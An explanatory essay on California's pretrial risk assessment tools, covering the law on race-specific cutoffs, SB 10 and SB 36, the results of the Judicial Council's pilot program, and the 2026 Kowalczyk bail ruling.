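A government probably could not lawfully use the cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.74. They would bring the error rates together, but they would apply a different rule to each race. Courts subject such rules to strict scrutiny under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. As Nguyen and colleagues describe this test, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Hellman considers it uncontroversial that race-specific cutoffs would trigger strict scrutiny and be unlikely to survive it. County C in Idem would face the same problem because it openly uses race to decide whom to detain.

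Hellman does see room for a tool to use race in another way, to decide which other facts to count. For example, it might score unstable housing only for white defendants if housing didn't help predict risk for Black defendants. Everyone would face the same cutoff, and each person would be scored only on facts that are informative for their group. Hellman argues that courts might not treat this as discrimination at all. In Idem, such a tool could correct County B's error, because education there misstates the risk of both races.

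A county may not be willing to risk it. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed constitutional provisions, court decisions, statutes and regulations, and found a consensus that these tools should not use race as an input. Their review did not test race-specific cutoffs, but those would probably meet similar resistance. Hellman also wrote before the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which has probably left less room for arguments like hers.

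A rule that never mentions race is much safer. Hellman explains that it normally triggers strict scrutiny only if officials adopted it because of its effect on a racial group, and foreseeing the effect is not enough. Education could therefore remain in a tool unless someone had included it because of its racial effect. The state could also move the single cutoff, but this would help little in the article's example. Recalculating with a cutoff of 0.8 gives false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.9 percent, a twentyfold gap. At 0.5 the gap is less than twofold, but only because the tool wrongly labels as risky 42 percent of the non-risky people in one group and 78 percent in the other.

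That leaves cutoffs that differ by county. A county could set its own cutoff based on how often local people with each score missed court or were rearrested, without classifying anyone by race. If its racial makeup differed from that of its neighbours, its choice could still widen or narrow the statewide gap between races.

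## What did the authors recommend, and what has happened since?

Solow-Niederman and colleagues end with advice for drafting future laws like SB 10. A statute should create few layers of discretion, since each body that can adjust a tool may change its fairness without the others noticing. The tool should use few facts about each defendant, which leaves less room for proxies. Officials should audit it with county data once courts are using it. Legislators should take particular care where the state and the county share a task, as they did under SB 10. The statute should also leave room to adjust the risk cutoffs, define fairness, and specify who decides what fairness requires.

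The first and fifth recommendations conflict somewhat, because the power to adjust cutoffs is itself a layer of discretion. They are compatible only if the statute gives that power to one named body, so a lot depends on the last recommendation, which is also the hardest to carry out.

### Idaho's attempt to define fairness

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill that did define fairness. The draft would have barred courts from using a pretrial tool until tests showed it was free of bias. To pass, a tool would have needed both predictive parity and balanced error rates across groups. Chouldechova's identity implies that no tool can meet both requirements when base rates differ across groups, unless its high-risk labels are never wrong.

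How badly a tool would fail depends on how far apart the base rates are. For a tool with a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups, the identity reduces to

FPR = 0.4 × p/(1−p)

Base rates of 45 and 42 percent give false positive rates of 33 and 29 percent. A statute could allow for that gap with a margin of five percentage points. But the Broward County base rates give false positive rates of 42 and 26 percent, and a margin wide enough to allow a 16-point gap would hardly test anything. Idaho's draft would therefore have worked as a ban wherever recorded rearrest rates differed much between groups. Some opponents of these tools would welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants one can enact it explicitly.

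Idaho dropped the fairness test from its bill before passing it. The law opens the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated. Openness is much easier to write into a law than fairness, but anyone who reads the records must still choose how to measure fairness.

### What California did instead

In November 2020, about 56 percent of California voters rejected SB 10, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25. Money bail remained, and counties kept their risk tools.

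The California Legislature had meanwhile passed SB 36 (2019), which regulates the tools without requiring any county to adopt one. The law follows the paper's advice on auditing quite closely. A local agency that scores defendants must validate its tool at least once every three years, using its own recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. The agency must also publish the factors the tool uses, the weight of each, and any validation studies. The Judicial Council must report annually on release, missed court dates and new charges, with breakdowns by race and risk level that SB 10 had not required.

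SB 36 does not define fairness, however. To "validate" a tool means to measure its accuracy and "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The law sets no limit on bias and does not require a county to change or abandon a tool that does badly, so a county can validate a tool by measuring a large racial disparity and publishing the result. SB 36 also directed the Council to recommend ways of reducing bias by July 2022. The Council first released that report in January 2023, according to *Pretrial Release*, the Judicial Council of California's web page on the law.

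SB 36 also requires bias to be measured at two levels but doesn't specify which takes priority. Tools are validated locally, while the yearly reports give each tool's accuracy by race across all the reporting counties that use it. The two results can conflict, as in the article's example of Simpson's paradox, even if both the county and the state comply with SB 36.

The yearly reports cover only part of the state. The reporting duties apply to agencies outside the state-funded programs only if the state pays for the work, and the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) covers 17 of the 58 superior courts. Four of those courts had stopped supplying case-level data because their record systems could not produce it, and Los Angeles had stopped in January 2023 while it replaced its system, which left 12 courts. About two-thirds of cases had no zip code for the defendant's home, so the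 Council could not publish the neighborhood figures that SB 36 calls for. It also withholds any figure based on fewer than 30 people, which protects privacy but makes small counties hard to audit.

### The pilot program

Most of what is known about the tools in California comes from a pilot program that the legislature funded with $75 million in 2019. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2023) reports that 16 projects in 17 counties assessed 422,151 people. County probation departments scored people, and judges used the results to decide whether to release them at or before arraignment.

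In the pilot program, control of the tools was more local than it would have been under SB 10. The Council did not approve a list of tools in advance, and each project chose one that suited its county, provided that the tool's factors and weights were public. The article had assumed that counties could adjust a tool's weights under SB 10, though the bill left this unclear. The Council did not let courts in the pilot program modify their tools, but they could switch to another. Sonoma County, for instance, replaced a tool it had developed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

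The Council compared people booked before and after each project began and reported these changes:

| | Misdemeanors | Felonies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release without money bail | +5.7% | +8.8% |
| New arrest or booking before the case ended | −5.8% | −2.4% |
| Missed court date | −6.8% | +2.5% |

More people were released, and those released were arrested less often. For misdemeanors, release rose by 9 percent for Black defendants and 4.8 percent for white defendants. Black defendants had been slightly less likely than white defendants to be released, and afterwards they were slightly more likely. For felonies, racial groups did not differ significantly.

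The projects started between August 2019 and June 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic complicates the comparison. From April to June 2020 an emergency rule set bail at $0 for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies, and some counties kept similar rules for longer. Many people the projects would otherwise have assessed left jail without a score or received a citation on the street instead of being booked. Courts also slowed down. The average time between release and the end of a felony case rose from 95 days to 174, which gave people more time to miss a hearing or be arrested.

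The Council's analysts left out people who were on release between January and June 2020. They also adjusted for the length of release, the type of offense, local $0 bail policies and how many residents were leaving home each day. But they had no data from counties outside the program and acknowledge that no one can be certain of the program's effect without such data.

Even a clean comparison would have tested the whole program, not just the risk scores. By the end, 14 of the 16 projects were reminding people of their court dates. In Alameda County, court attendance among people released without bail was 47 percent in 2019. It rose to 70 percent after text and phone reminders began, and to 87 percent after staff started checking that the phone numbers were correct. These are before-and-after figures from the same disrupted period, but they suggest that some of the program's benefit may have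 come from reminders rather than prediction.

### Did "high risk" mean the same thing everywhere?

The article's third example assumes one cutoff for everyone, which California does not have. SB 36 treats the sorting of scores into degrees of risk as part of a "release conditions framework", which the local agency and the court use to decide what to recommend. The Judicial Council of California lists a separate framework for each county that has one, including seven counties that use the PSA. Alameda, Los Angeles and Modoc have none, and Napa and Tulare replaced theirs partway through the period. The Council groups PSA scores into lower, middle and higher for its own tables, but warns that counties might not use those groups. So counties with the same tool could treat the same score differently, and a county could change its approach without changing its tool.

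The levels also differ from tool to tool. The Judicial Council of California gives the share of released people at each level who were arrested again before their cases ended:

| Tool | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORAS-PAT (3 levels) | 17% | 36% | 68% | 68% |
| PSA (6 levels) | 15% | 26% | 39% | 72% |
| VPRAI (5 levels) | 18% | 12% | 21% | 70% |
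| VPRAI-R (6 levels) | 23% | 36% | 50% | 79% |

A "3" could mean anything from a one-in-five to a two-in-three chance of arrest. Part of the spread may come from differences between the counties, since each tool covered a different set.

The article's cutoff of 0.7 looks more realistic when compared with the last column than with the federal figure of under 20 percent. In the pilot counties, around 70 percent or more of people at the highest level were arrested again. The measures differ, since many arrests never lead to charges, and the pandemic lengthened the period in which people could be arrested again. But a California court could set a cutoff near 0.7 for new arrests and still label a fair number of people high risk.

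The Council concluded that all four tools work as intended. It judged them mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. By the usual standards for criminal justice tools, the AUCs were good to excellent for new arrests and missed court dates, but mostly only fair for violent arrests. On the VPRAI, however, people at the lowest level were arrested more often than people at the next level up.

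AUCs differed somewhat by race and gender, but in no consistent direction across tools. This is little evidence either way in the COMPAS dispute, because AUC measures how well a tool ranks people within a group, and two groups can have the same AUC but very different false positive rates.

The Council's summary reports no reversal like the one in the article's second example, but it combines each tool's results across counties, so it couldn't show one. The PSA results may mostly reflect Los Angeles, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the pilot's PSA assessments. Los Angeles probably makes up a smaller share of the validation, which covers only people who were released and whose cases had ended. Even so, a tool could rank defendants badly in Tuolumne County without visibly changing the combined results. The Council also produced separate studies for nine counties in 2022, including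 Sacramento and Sonoma, which both use the PSA. Comparing error rates by race in those two counties with the combined rates would directly test the concern the article raises.

### How much depends on the tool?

All 58 superior courts now use a risk tool, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). The choice is still local, but 37 counties use the PSA or are switching to it. Counties said they chose it because it needs no interview and saves staff time. These reasons are sensible but unrelated to fairness. California is moving toward one dominant tool, though no public body has decided that it is the fairest. This is close to what Solow-Niederman and colleagues meant by making such choices by accident.

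Even so, the tool affects fewer releases than the debate over SB 10 might suggest. Between July 2024 and June 2025, courts outside Los Angeles reported 227,496 people released to await trial within two days of booking. Here is how they got out:

| Type of release | People |
| --- | --- |
| Cited and released by the jail | 128,231 |
| Bail | 70,038 |
| Judge's order, on a promise to return | 20,408 |
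| Judge's order, with monitoring | 8,819 |

Judges read risk reports for the last two groups, which make up 13 percent of the total. Most of the others left jail with a citation or by paying bail. Among people released more than two days after booking, the two groups made up 70 percent.

A county's booking and citation practices therefore affect which defendants the tool scores. If one sheriff cites and releases most people arrested for minor offenses and another holds them, the two courts will see very different defendants, and the same tool may perform differently in each. The article concentrates on who controls the formula, but control over booking and citation may matter just as much, and SB 36 barely addresses it.

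How quickly people are released also depends on the county, because there is no statewide 24-hour rule for low-risk people like the one in SB 10. In 2024–25, only 29 courts had procedures for using risk reports to release people before arraignment, and that number may fall. The legislature cut the program's funding from $70 million to about $64 million for 2025–26, and the Council expected it to drop to about $49 million the year after. Courts told the Council they planned to limit early review as a result.

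### A limit on what a high score can justify

On 30 April 2026, the California Supreme Court decided *In re Kowalczyk* (S277910), which restricts detention regardless of what a risk assessment tool predicts. Gerald Kowalczyk had tried to buy a hamburger with six credit cards, at least three of which other people had lost. He had 64 earlier convictions, mostly for misdemeanors, and The Marshall Project (2026) reports that his pretrial risk assessment score was in the highest category. A judge in San Mateo County set bail at $75,000, then denied bail when he asked for a lower amount. He spent six months in jail before pleading no contest to a misdemeanor.

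In *In re Kowalczyk*, Guerrero (2026) wrote for the court that judges may deny bail only in the cases the state constitution lists. Apart from capital crimes, these are felonies involving violence or sexual assault, and felonies where the defendant has threatened someone with great bodily harm. For these felonies, the judge must also find clear and convincing evidence of a substantial likelihood that the person would seriously hurt someone or carry out the threat. In every other case, a judge who requires money bail must generally set an amount the defendant can reasonably attain. The decision builds on *In re Humphrey* (2021), in which the court held that judges may not jail people solely because they are poor.

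A high score can therefore support stricter conditions of release for someone like Kowalczyk, but it can't justify detention by itself. A score would be most relevant in the violent cases where detention remains possible, but there a judge must decide whether the person would cause great bodily harm, which most of California's tools do not predict. Of the tools the Council studied, only the PSA has a separate scale for violence, and the tools generally predicted violent arrests least well. After the ruling, cutoffs for general risk probably matter less for detention and more for conditions of release such as GPS monitoring.

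### What judges and lawyers do with the scores

The article mostly examines risk tools up to the point where a judge receives the score. Kowalczyk's case shows how much can happen after that. The prosecutor asked the judge to keep bail at $75,000, and the defense argued that Kowalczyk was poor and unlikely to flee. The judge went further than the prosecutor had asked, citing Kowalczyk's earlier convictions, his past failures under supervision, and doubt that he would return to court. Risk tools count much the same facts, so it is hard to tell whether the score added anything to the decision.

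The pilot program's totals also suggest that a person's chance of release depends a lot on the court. Outside Los Angeles, judges released 47 percent of the people they considered in medium-sized counties and 26 percent in large ones. In Los Angeles, judges deciding before arraignment released only 6 percent, though people they turned down could seek release again at arraignment. These counties differ in their defendants as well as their judges, so the gaps don't measure judicial attitudes. A closer measure is how often judges depart from recommendations based on the tool, which SB 36 requires the Council to report. But the Council could make that comparison in only 12 counties, partly because some agencies pass on the score without recommending anything.

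Interviews give a better idea of why judges follow or ignore a score. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that they used pretrial scores selectively. Scores helped them get through routine hearings quickly and justify a decision if it drew criticism. They often discounted scores that conflicted with their own sense of a case. If this is typical, the same cutoff has much more influence in some kinds of case than in others, and an audit of the tool alone would not show the difference.

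In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on 23 interviews with judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, Dasha Pruss found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's risk assessment tool, which was meant for sentencing, not pretrial release. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributed this to how the tool was developed and introduced, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms. The state's sentencing commission had altered it after years of opposition, and information about it reached judges poorly. Counties also had different customs about ordering the reports that were supposed to include its results, so a judge in a county that rarely ordered them might never see a score.
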